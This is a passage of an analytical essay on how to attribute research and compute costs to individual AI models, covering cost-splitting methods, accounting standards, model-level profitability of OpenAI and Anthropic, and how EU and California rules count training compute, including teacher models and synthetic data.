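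Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, reported that training the Evolved Transformer took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, far less than the five-cars figure that many people took to be the emissions from training one AI model. Patterson put the emissions of the search at about 1,300 times those of training the model. The ratio is that high partly because Patterson compared a search in Georgia with training in Iowa, where Google had much cleaner electricity. The search used about 270 times as much chip time as the training.

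The original paper made the misreading easy by listing the search in its opening table under the heading "Training one model", directly below the 192 pounds for an ordinary Transformer. Strubell later co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which agrees that the figure doesn't represent ordinary training and that developers intend to reuse the result of a search. It also notes that reported emissions from pre-training have since passed the original estimate, with 1,248 tons for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tons for Meta's Llama 3 family.

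Patterson and colleagues were right about the size of the search and about reuse, and their payback calculation shows that the search was worth doing. But neither reuse nor that calculation determines whether Meena should be charged for all 3.2 tons, half of them or almost none. The calculation also leaves out searches that found nothing useful, which belong in the cost per successful discovery.

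They also accept that the final run doesn't reflect the total cost of training, because getting the setup right often takes many attempts. They doubt that outsiders could ever verify what a paper reports about this preliminary work, and suggest that researchers might develop a rule of thumb for estimating its cost from that of the final run. In one project they cite, exploration took about as much compute as final training.

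### Spreading a discovery over later models

Suppose a lab spends $90 million on a method and expects three models to use it. An equal split charges each model $30 million, which is also the Shapley value if all three need the method. If the method becomes less useful over time, the lab can give each model a weight and charge in proportion:

charge to a model = cost of the method × the model's weight ÷ sum of all weights

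If usefulness halves with each model, the weights are 1, ½ and ¼, which add up to 1.75. The charges are then about $51 million for the first model ($90 million ÷ 1.75), $26 million for the second and $13 million for the third.

Now suppose a fourth model also uses the method:

| $ million | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, three models | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Equal, four models | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
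| Halving, three models | 51 | 26 | 13 | – |
| Halving, four models | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 |

The first three models become cheaper even though the lab finished them long ago and nothing about them has changed. Under the equal split, their charges keep falling with each new model that uses the method. Under halving, the first model's charge can never fall below $45 million, because the weights never add up to more than 2, however many models use the method. Halving therefore gives more stable figures, but only by assuming that later models will get little from the method.

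That assumption can easily be wrong when savings are measured in dollars. If a method saves 20% of the cost of one run and 10% of the cost of the next, it saves more on the second run if that run costs three times as much. If the percentage saved halves with each model while training budgets triple, the dollar savings grow by half each time. Charging in proportion to savings then puts the largest share on the last model, with charges of $19 million, $28 million and $43 million.

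A lab can decide in advance how many models will share a method's cost. If it plans for three and a fourth appears, the fourth uses the method free. If only two appear, the lab records the remaining $30 million as a loss. This works well for judging teams or setting budgets because past results don't change. A researcher studying what models actually cost would do better to recalculate all the shares and give the date of the calculation.

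### How long methods last and who else uses them

There are few direct measurements of how long a training method stays useful, but recent models suggest that this varies widely. Olmo 3, released in 2025, is still a Transformer, a design from 2017. Llama 4, also from 2025, relies on distillation and on networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, ideas that Patterson and colleagues trace to papers from 2015 and 2017.

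The Evolved Transformer was a leading design for a much shorter time. Google ran the search that found it in December 2018, and by September 2021 the company had a newer design, described in *Primer* (2021). Patterson says the newer design matched the original Transformer's accuracy with a quarter of the computation. The search for it emitted an estimated 2.06 tons, less than the search for the Evolved Transformer.

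These examples favour methods that survived, because nobody lists the ideas that labs dropped after one model. Settings and data recipes probably become outdated sooner than general designs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. A setting tuned for one model may need new tests when the next run is ten or a hundred times larger. It makes sense to charge the cost of tuning a recipe to the model it was for, and to spread only the cost of broader methods over several models. Of the examples above, only the Evolved Transformer shows how soon a successor can appear, so a lab that assumes a method will be used in three models is mostly guessing.

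Rivals can also use a method without paying for it. Google published the code for the Evolved Transformer so anyone could train with it, and Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek's architecture. The lab still has to divide the full $90 million among its own models, however many outsiders benefit. If three rival models also use the method, the lab charges $30 million to each of its own three models, and the rivals record only what they spent adapting and testing it.

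Someone studying the whole industry might instead divide the $90 million equally among all six models, at $15 million each. Both calculations are valid, but they can't be mixed. Charging the lab's three models $30 million each and the three rival models $15 million each would give a total of $135 million for a method that cost $90 million.

A method can also lose its commercial value long before it stops working, because rivals copy it. Suppose customers pay extra for the first model because no rival can match it, but every rival has the method by the time the second comes out. A lab that divides the cost according to extra profit would then charge the whole $90 million to the first model, even though the next two train with the same method.

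A lab can benefit from rivals' publications too. Suppose a competitor publishes an equally good method before the lab starts its third model, and adopting it costs almost nothing. The third model would not need the lab's own discovery, so the stand-alone test would limit its charge to almost nothing. The lab would then have to charge the $90 million to the first two models, at $45 million each.

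## Company accounts and the profit of a single model

Company accounts assign costs to years rather than to individual models. If a lab pays for a model in one year and sells it in the next, neither year's profit or loss shows whether sales of the model covered its cost. Reporting rules determine how much of that cost the lab can carry forward to the year it sells the model.

### What the reporting rules allow

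Under US rules set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a company generally records research and development as an expense in the period when it does the work. Equipment that the company could later use for something else is an exception. A GPU cluster qualifies because it can train other models, so a lab that owns its chips records them as an asset and spreads their cost over the years it uses them.

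Under separate rules for software, a company can record part of the cost of internal-use software as an asset. This can include software that customers use only over the internet. The older rule divided a project into stages and allowed companies to record costs as an asset mainly while programmers were building and testing the product.

In September 2025, FASB removed the stages. Under the new text, a company starts recording an asset once management has committed to funding the project and the company will probably complete it and use the software as intended. A project doesn't meet this test while its development is significantly uncertain, for example because it relies on novel features that the developers haven't yet shown to work. The change becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, but companies can adopt it earlier.

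Even if a lab applied the software rules to a frontier model, it would probably have to expense most of the cost immediately, because developers often don't know how well a new model will work until they have done most of the training. The cost of a small update to a proven model would more easily qualify to be capitalized.

The international standard, IAS 38, also treats research as an immediate expense, but it requires a company to record development spending as an asset once the project meets six conditions. The company must show that it:

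- can technically complete the product
- intends to complete it
- is able to use or sell it
- can explain how it will produce future benefits
- has the resources to finish
- can measure the spending reliably

If a company can't separate research from development, it has to treat all the spending as research. It also can't reclassify a past expense as an asset when a project succeeds. The cost of an early ablation therefore remains an expense even if its result is later used in a profitable model.

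MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, where companies generally report under international accounting standards or close equivalents. R&D compute makes up roughly half of the operating expenses Epoch AI took from their prospectuses, which suggests that neither company recorded much of its training costs as an asset.

Anthropic pays for compute and recognises the expense "as compute becomes available to us", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. If it finishes a training run in December and starts selling the model in January, its accounts show the training cost in the year before any revenue from the model.

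### Which of Anthropic's losses matters

Anthropic's filings contain two different measures of loss. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, although the company's operating expenses were $12.65 billion. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans investors can exchange for shares. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains, the notes rise in value when Anthropic's value rises, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

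The operating result leaves out this charge, so it is the better starting point for judging models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the revenue and operating losses in this table:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 |
| Operating loss | 2.98 | 8.06 | 0.69 |
| Separate charge on notes and similar instruments | 5.4 | 34.3 | 72.4 |

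The operating result can still include costs that have nothing to do with models. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo. Without the $2.0 billion donation-matching charge mentioned earlier, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

### Amodei's argument that each model is like a company

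Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that yearly accounts can make a lab look worse as its models succeed. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example he gave in an interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

A lab spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on a successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, and that year the lab spends $10 billion on a third model. The company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each of the first two models earned twice its cost.

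Amodei is in effect treating each model as an asset whose cost belongs to the year of its sales. The reporting rules would produce his picture only if the lab could carry the whole cost forward:

| Result, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab expenses everything immediately | −100 | −800 | −8,000 |
| Lab carries forward the final run, 10% of the cost | −90 | −710 | −7,100 |
| Lab carries forward everything | 0 | +100 | +1,000 |

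The middle row uses roughly OpenAI's share of final runs in 2024 and assumes that every final run qualifies as an asset. Even then, the losses fall by only about a tenth, because the other 90% is research that the lab expenses immediately. Switching from US to international standards would therefore bring a lab's accounts only slightly closer to Amodei's.

The example also shows how the company's result depends on growth. If each model earns k times its cost a year later, and spending on models grows by a factor of g each year, then:

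company profit ÷ company spending = k ÷ g − 1

With k = 2 and g = 10, the company loses 80 cents for every dollar it spends. It breaks even when spending growth slows to a doubling each year, and if spending stops growing, it makes a dollar of profit for every dollar spent.

Amodei expects this to end in one of two ways. Labs may become unable to make models any larger, which would leave them with a large and very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, and the lab would take a one-time loss on its last big investment. In the example, if the $10 billion model were no better than its predecessor and also earned $2 billion, the lab would lose $8 billion on it, far more than the $1.1 billion it made on the first two models combined.

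### Whether the cost includes research

The argument depends on what Amodei means by a model's cost. Let R be the revenue from a model after the cost of serving users, F the cost of its final run and S its share of research. Then:

profit = R − F − S

If R is twice F, the profit is F − S, so the model pays for itself only if its share of research is no larger than the cost of its final run. For that to happen, the multiplier described earlier can't be higher than 2.

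Most of the measured multipliers are higher. The next table applies them to a model with a $100 million final run and $200 million left after serving costs:

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Research charged, $ million | Profit, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for older projects | 2.2 | 120 | −20 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 340 | −240 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | 460 | −360 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 710 | −610 |
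| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | 940 | −840 |

SmolLM3, with a multiplier of about 1.6, would make $40 million. The company figures probably overstate the costs that should be assigned to one model, because they include experiments for later models, but none of these multipliers includes salaries. A return of twice the cost of the final run is therefore unlikely to cover the full cost of a model at a lab that does its own research.

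Amodei's wording could mean that a model's cost covers only the training run or that it also includes research. "You train a model that costs $100 million" sounds like a training run, but he later says that each new model needs "much more upfront R&D investment". His arithmetic suggests the broader meaning. In his example, the company's losses equal the cost of the models minus its revenue, with no separate amount for research, so the research must already be in the cost.

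That makes the example consistent, but the assumed return becomes much more ambitious. With OpenAI's multiplier, a model that costs $100 million in all has a final run of about $10 million. If the model earned $200 million, that would be about 21 times the cost of the final run.

Amodei's example also leaves out serving costs, though he acknowledges them, so its $200 million is revenue rather than R. The model breaks even only if the lab keeps at least half of that revenue after serving users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a margin of 33% for OpenAI in 2025. At that margin, the lab would keep $66 million after serving costs and lose $34 million on the model. At the 85% margin that Tom's Hardware calculates for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it would keep $170 million and make a profit of $70 million.

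The two readings give very different results for OpenAI in 2024. The company had revenue of $4 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving and hosting, according to press figures cited by Sevilla and colleagues. The remaining $1.6 billion was 3.3 times the estimated cost of that year's final training runs, which is above Amodei's twofold return, but less than a third of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

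Matching each year's revenue to the previous year's research, as in Amodei's example, improves OpenAI's result but still leaves a loss. In 2025, OpenAI had about $4.3 billion of its $13.1 billion in revenue left after paying for the compute to serve users. That is 86 cents for each dollar it spent on R&D compute in 2024, before subtracting any salaries.

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax took in $53 million and spent $38 million on compute for serving users. The remaining $15 million was less than half the estimated $32 million cost of its final training runs for the full year, so its models weren't covering even their own training costs.

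### How much GPT-5 earned

The most detailed public attempt to calculate the profit of one model is Sevilla and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5, published in January 2026 and revised in March. They had only company-wide figures, so they studied everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes revenue from older models such as GPT-4o.

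They estimate the bundle's revenue at about $6 billion and the cost of serving users at about $4 billion. That leaves roughly $2 billion of gross profit, or a margin of about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. They also estimate other costs of running the business:

- $1 billion for staff
- $0.5 billion for sales and marketing
- $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative costs

After these costs, but before counting any research spending, the bundle roughly broke even. The staff figure depends on an assumption that 40% of pay went to running models, to match the share of compute that went to serving users. OpenAI's agreement to share about 20% of revenue with Microsoft would cost another $1.2 billion, but Sevilla and colleagues exclude it because they see it as dividing profits between the two companies, not as a cost of the models.

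For research, they start with an estimate of $15 billion for OpenAI's total R&D spending in 2025, including $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff pay and $1 billion for data. They say there is no clear way to assign part of this to GPT-5. As an illustration, they charge the bundle with everything OpenAI spent on R&D between the release of its o3 model in mid-April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. This comes to about $5 billion, so the bundle loses about $3 billion.

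The $5 billion is probably too high for the period they chose. They assign 35% of the year's R&D to these 113 days, which are 31% of the year. Because spending was rising and the midpoint of the period is in June, before the middle of the year, the period's share should be below 31%. At their assumed growth rate of 2.3 times a year, the share is about 29%, or $4.4 billion, which makes the loss smaller but doesn't change the conclusion.

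| $ billion | Earned | Development cost charged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit against four months of R&D | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| The same with the corrected share | 2 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| After staff, marketing and administration | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| With GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales | 4 | More than 7 | Below −3 |
| Gross profit against the final run only | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |

The last row uses the $390 million estimated earlier for GPT-4.5, whose final run was probably larger than GPT-5's. GPT-5 could easily have earned several times the cost of its final run and still have lost billions under a broader definition of cost.

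Adding GPT-5.2 lengthens the sales period but also adds development costs. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the larger bundle might break even after three more months of sales, which looks optimistic. At February 2026's gross profit of about $700 million a month, closing a gap of more than $3 billion would take over four months, and rivals could release better models in the meantime.

The R&D charge errs in both directions. It leaves out earlier work on reasoning models such as o1, which probably helped GPT-5, and includes some research that will mainly help later models. The revenue figure has a similar problem, because GPT-4o and other older products earned some of the $6 billion but the bundle isn't charged for developing them.

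Serving costs are also hard to predict. FutureSearch (2024) estimated that OpenAI's API, the service through which developers pay to use its models, had a gross margin of about 75% in mid-2024. The group now considers its conclusion about profitability too optimistic. Its calculation did not include the number of tokens per question, so it missed the rise in cost when reasoning models began to write much longer answers. Gross margin also excludes research costs, so even a 75% margin would not have shown that the models were profitable.

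### A better result at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are much more favourable to Amodei's argument. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue, or about $10.8 billion, after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That sum has to cover research and general overheads.

If the models sold in that half-year are charged with research from the same six months, they fall just short of breaking even, because the company made an operating loss of $0.7 billion. But much of that research was for models Anthropic hadn't yet released. If a typical project takes about half a year to reach customers, it makes more sense to charge the models on sale with the previous six months' research.

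Anthropic's filings don't list research costs for the second half of 2025, but operating expenses set an upper limit. They were $12.65 billion for the full year and about $3.3 billion for the first half, which leaves about $9.4 billion for the second. This includes the cost of serving customers and probably the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The $10.8 billion from the next half-year covers all of these expenses and leaves $1.4 billion.

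Anthropic's models, taken together, probably earned back their research costs with a delay of six months. A single Claude model may still have lost money, because strong sales of one model can offset another's losses in the company-wide total.

OpenAI differs from Anthropic partly because of its free users, who accounted for 40–50% of its serving compute in 2025. After subtracting only the $4.5 billion it spent on serving paying users, OpenAI kept about 66% of its revenue. Anthropic kept 85% on the same basis in early 2026, or about 81% after also subtracting the highest estimate of the cost of free access.

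Growth also helped reduce Anthropic's operating loss, which fell from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose 14-fold over that period, while R&D expense rose about fivefold. In Amodei's example, revenue and spending both grow tenfold, so the loss does too.

These results may not last. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $0.40 in early 2025. It links the increase to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand rose faster than expected, it could sell more without paying for much more compute. It warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

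### Whether research is an investment or a running cost

One reply to the GPT-5 estimate is that OpenAI's R&D spending also paid for part of GPT-6. On the figures above, the GPT-5 bundle would at least break even if no more than 40% of the $5 billion were charged to it and the rest to later models.

However, the same rule would charge GPT-5 for a share of earlier research. Suppose the lab charges half of each model's research cost to the next model. GPT-5 keeps $2.5 billion of its own $5 billion. If R&D spending grows 2.3-fold a year, the previous four months cost about $3.8 billion, and GPT-5 inherits half of that, or $1.9 billion. Its total charge falls only from $5 billion to $4.4 billion. Spreading research costs over later models moves costs between them, but it can't make a series profitable if the series earns less than its research costs.

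Another problem with Amodei's argument is that it treats spending on the next model as optional. An ordinary company can stop building factories and live off the old ones for a while, but a lab that stopped research might lose its customers within months. Sevilla and colleagues say that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release.

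A rough calculation shows what stopping might be worth. GPT-5's gross profit was about $500 million a month. If it had stayed at that level for three months and then halved every three months as customers left, it would have totaled $3 billion, with $1.5 billion in the first three months and $1.5 billion after that. This is still less than the R&D that Sevilla and colleagues charge to the bundle.

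Anthropic's position suggests that customers can leave quickly. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. The commentator Zvi attributes slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when rival models were relatively strong. He interprets the prospectus as showing that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also shorten the time during which a lab can charge a premium.

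If a lab needs some research just to keep its existing customers, that research is closer to a running cost than to an investment. The lab could subtract it from R each month and treat only the remainder as spending on future growth. No lab publishes this split, and it would be hard to estimate because the same experiment can help a lab both keep up with rivals and move ahead of them.

Customers' spending is also hard to divide among models. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Many of them probably used several versions of Claude during that year. A customer who started with an older model and now pays for a newer one may have stayed because of either model, or because they expected another.

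Labs also can't cut their costs as quickly as Amodei's example implies. Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November 2026, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments regardless of use. For now, demand for Claude exceeds the available compute, so Anthropic could use chips freed from research to serve more customers. If stopping research later drove those customers away, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips.

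## Counting the compute that shaped a model's weights or training data

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. To enforce such a law, a regulator needs a figure in FLOP for each model, and the figures for different models don't have to add up to the developer's total compute. The EU's detailed published rules for calculating this figure mostly count compute that went directly into a model's weights (parameters) or its training data, and they leave out most research.

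### The EU rule item by item

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the Act gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. The details are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex then deals with particular cases:

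| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training weights that the model inherits or merges | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No |
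| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Synthetic data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In the Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. If the experiment fails and the developer discards every sample, none of the compute counts. Keeping a few samples from a poor batch can therefore add the compute for the whole batch to the count.

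The exception for public data can also exclude a lot of compute. The Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on synthetic data for Olmo 3 and publishes its training data, so it could leave those hours out of its count. Olmo 3 is far below 10²⁵ FLOP either way, but a larger developer could lower its count by publishing its data. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

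Under attribution, a model's total includes all the compute used to train any weights it inherits. If ten companies each build a model on the same base, the base's full training compute counts toward each of the ten models. Epoch AI's database treats base models the same way. However, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't usually take on the developer's obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

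The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) similarly proposed that different versions from one developer would normally count as one model if they were built on the same large pre-training run. Under that draft, Olmo 3's Think and Instruct would be two versions of one model at each size, so nobody would need to divide the base model's compute between them.

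Developers count compute more narrowly for a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. They include only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so compute used to generate private synthetic data counts only toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

Developers often have to estimate their compute before training ends, because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

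The two standard formulas can differ by more than 30%. For pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model, multiplying parameters by tokens gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying the reported GPU-hours by the chips' peak speed and the team's 41% utilisation gives 1.53 × 10²⁴, which is 45% more. The second figure is probably too high, because the reported hours include crashes and slow periods.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail.

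There is no good evidence that the Commission has revised the counting rule. In May 2026, its page for the guidelines offered only the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written in July 2026, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the same 10²³ criterion, so the dates are probably mistakes. The threshold may change sooner than the counting rule, because LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

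### One model, four totals

Suppose a lab uses a large teacher model to generate private training data for a smaller model, which it then releases. It also trains a reward model, which scores the smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning. The table gives four ways to count the smaller model's compute, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| | Final run | EU rule | EU rule plus teacher and reward model | Everything |
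|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Training the reward model | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ablations | – | – | – | 5 |
| Failed run | – | – | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4.5** | **14.6** | **21.6** |

All four totals are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the last two are above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Adding the teacher's compute is enough on its own to push the total past California's threshold. The synthetic data adds only 0.5 to the final run, which is less than the 30% error the Commission allows.

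Small differences in what the lab did can also change the EU count. If it had published the synthetic data, the count would be 4. If it had started the final run from weights saved during the failed run, the count would be 6.5, because the failed run would then have contributed to the model's weights.

### How other rules treat the same compute

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The count for the example is therefore 4. On a plain reading, it doesn't include the compute used to make the training data, train the teacher or run the ablations. Adding the stages together matters more as labs use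 more compute for reinforcement learning. A model with 8 units of pre-training and 3 of reinforcement learning would pass the threshold only because the law counts both.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used both FLOP and dollars to define which models it covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if that compute cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

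With H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a run of that size would have passed both of the bill's tests. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would have cost $98 million and the bill would not have applied, even though the model would have been identical. The $100 million threshold covered only the price of the training compute, so a lab wouldn't have had to add research salaries or divide them among its models.

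The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, sets out its preferred rules for measuring training compute in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. The rules exclude discarded versions and branches from the count because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. They also exclude calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, and they allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Separately trained models count as one model only if the developer combines them and trains the result further. A chat model and a separate safety filter are therefore counted separately, even if users always encounter them together.

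The Forum doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models in its principles, so its count for the example is also 4. Under the principles, if several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that counts like these have become less informative. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute and was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. In the example, pre-training makes up 67% of the EU count and 14% of all the compute. Even a complete count would weight every operation equally, although some kinds of training improve a model far more per FLOP than others.

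### The Joint Research Centre study

The EU's Joint Research Centre published a more systematic proposal by outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest counting a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs made specifically for this model, which depend on the model's current state?

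They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search passes the test's second question because the games reflected the system's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

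Their second case is Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute trained partly on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models wrote answers to a set of prompts, another model graded them, and the team built pairs from the results. Erben and colleagues don't count the compute used to make the pairs, because other developers could reuse them. They do count the step in which an earlier version of Tülu calculates how likely it would be to give each answer, since those numbers are useful only for training this model. That step and the training on the pairs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the model's total of 4 × 10²⁵, but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

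The study and the EU guidelines differ most clearly on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable data even if it is private, so their count for the example is 4, not 4.5. They compare generating such data to assembling any other data set and argue that a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher count than one that buys it. They acknowledge that the Act's recital supports the opposite view. The Commission followed the recital for private data, which seems to be the right reading of the law, but two identical models can now have different counts depending on whether the developer published the data.

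Erben and colleagues also differ from the EU guidelines on merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten separate models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines their weights into one network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because they doubt that combining the models creates many new abilities. Under the EU guidelines, all ten count, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

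They also propose that developers use both standard formulas and take the geometric mean of the results, which for Olmo 3 would be about 1.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a second proposed rule, developers could skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. The synthetic data in the example would qualify, since it makes up 11% of the EU count.

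### Whether to count the teacher

The main objection to the EU rule is that it leaves out the teacher model's training compute. A developer can use most of its compute to train a teacher, train a much smaller student on the teacher's outputs, and report only the student's training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation as one way developers could get around compute thresholds.

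A teacher model can take far more compute to train than its student, as Meta's Llama 4 models show. On the assumptions used earlier, training the teacher, Behemoth, took at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Meta completed it, which is well above the EU's threshold. Training Scout, one of its students, on the same amount of text would have taken about 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

The result also depends on how Meta counts the teacher's predictions. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher but not the compute used to run one, so the latter presumably counts under the general rule. Running Behemoth over 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding that to Scout's training compute gives 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But Behemoth taught the smaller models during its own training, which required the same predictions anyway, so Meta could argue that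 the predictions are part of Behemoth's training and don't count.

Erben and colleagues address part of this problem. They would count the compute used to run a teacher with fixed weights, but not the compute used to train it. They would count the training of both models if the two train together and improve each other. Their second question fits ordinary distillation poorly, though. They list a teacher's detailed predictions as inputs that depend on the model in training, but a finished teacher gives the same predictions for a text whichever student learns from them. They acknowledge that distillation needs more work.

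One reason to exclude the teacher's training is that a developer may not know how much compute it took. A company can distil a rival's model through the public service that sells access to it, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation warns that this can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The rival rarely publishes its training compute, so the copier couldn't report it accurately. UltraFeedback, a data set that Erben and colleagues describe, contains outputs from 17 models, many of whose developers have not disclosed their training compute.

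Counting the teacher in full can also make small models look far more capable than they are. Suppose a teacher takes 10 units to train and has ten students, each with 0.5 units of training of its own. The lab has used 15 units in all:

| Treatment of the teacher | Count for each student | Sum for ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.5 | 5 |
| Divided equally | 1.5 | 15 |
| Counted in full for each | 10.5 | 105 |

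With full counting, the total is seven times the compute the lab used, and every student's count is above 10²⁶, however little it learned. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among the students gives the correct total but has the same flaw as dividing the shared base of Olmo 3. Adding a second student would cut the first one's count from 10.5 to 5.5 without making it any less capable.

One argument for leaving the teacher's compute out of a student's count is that the student gains only what it learns from the teacher's outputs, while a model that inherits a base's weights starts with everything the base can do. A small student may learn very little of what the teacher gained from its compute. This is a better argument than double counting, which isn't a good reason on its own because the EU rule already counts a shared base in full for each model built on it, and the regulator has no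 reason to add up the results.

These arguments are much weaker if the same lab trains both models and never releases the teacher. The lab knows exactly how much compute it used to train the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. If the student's training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk then applies to neither model, even though the student may have much of the teacher's ability.

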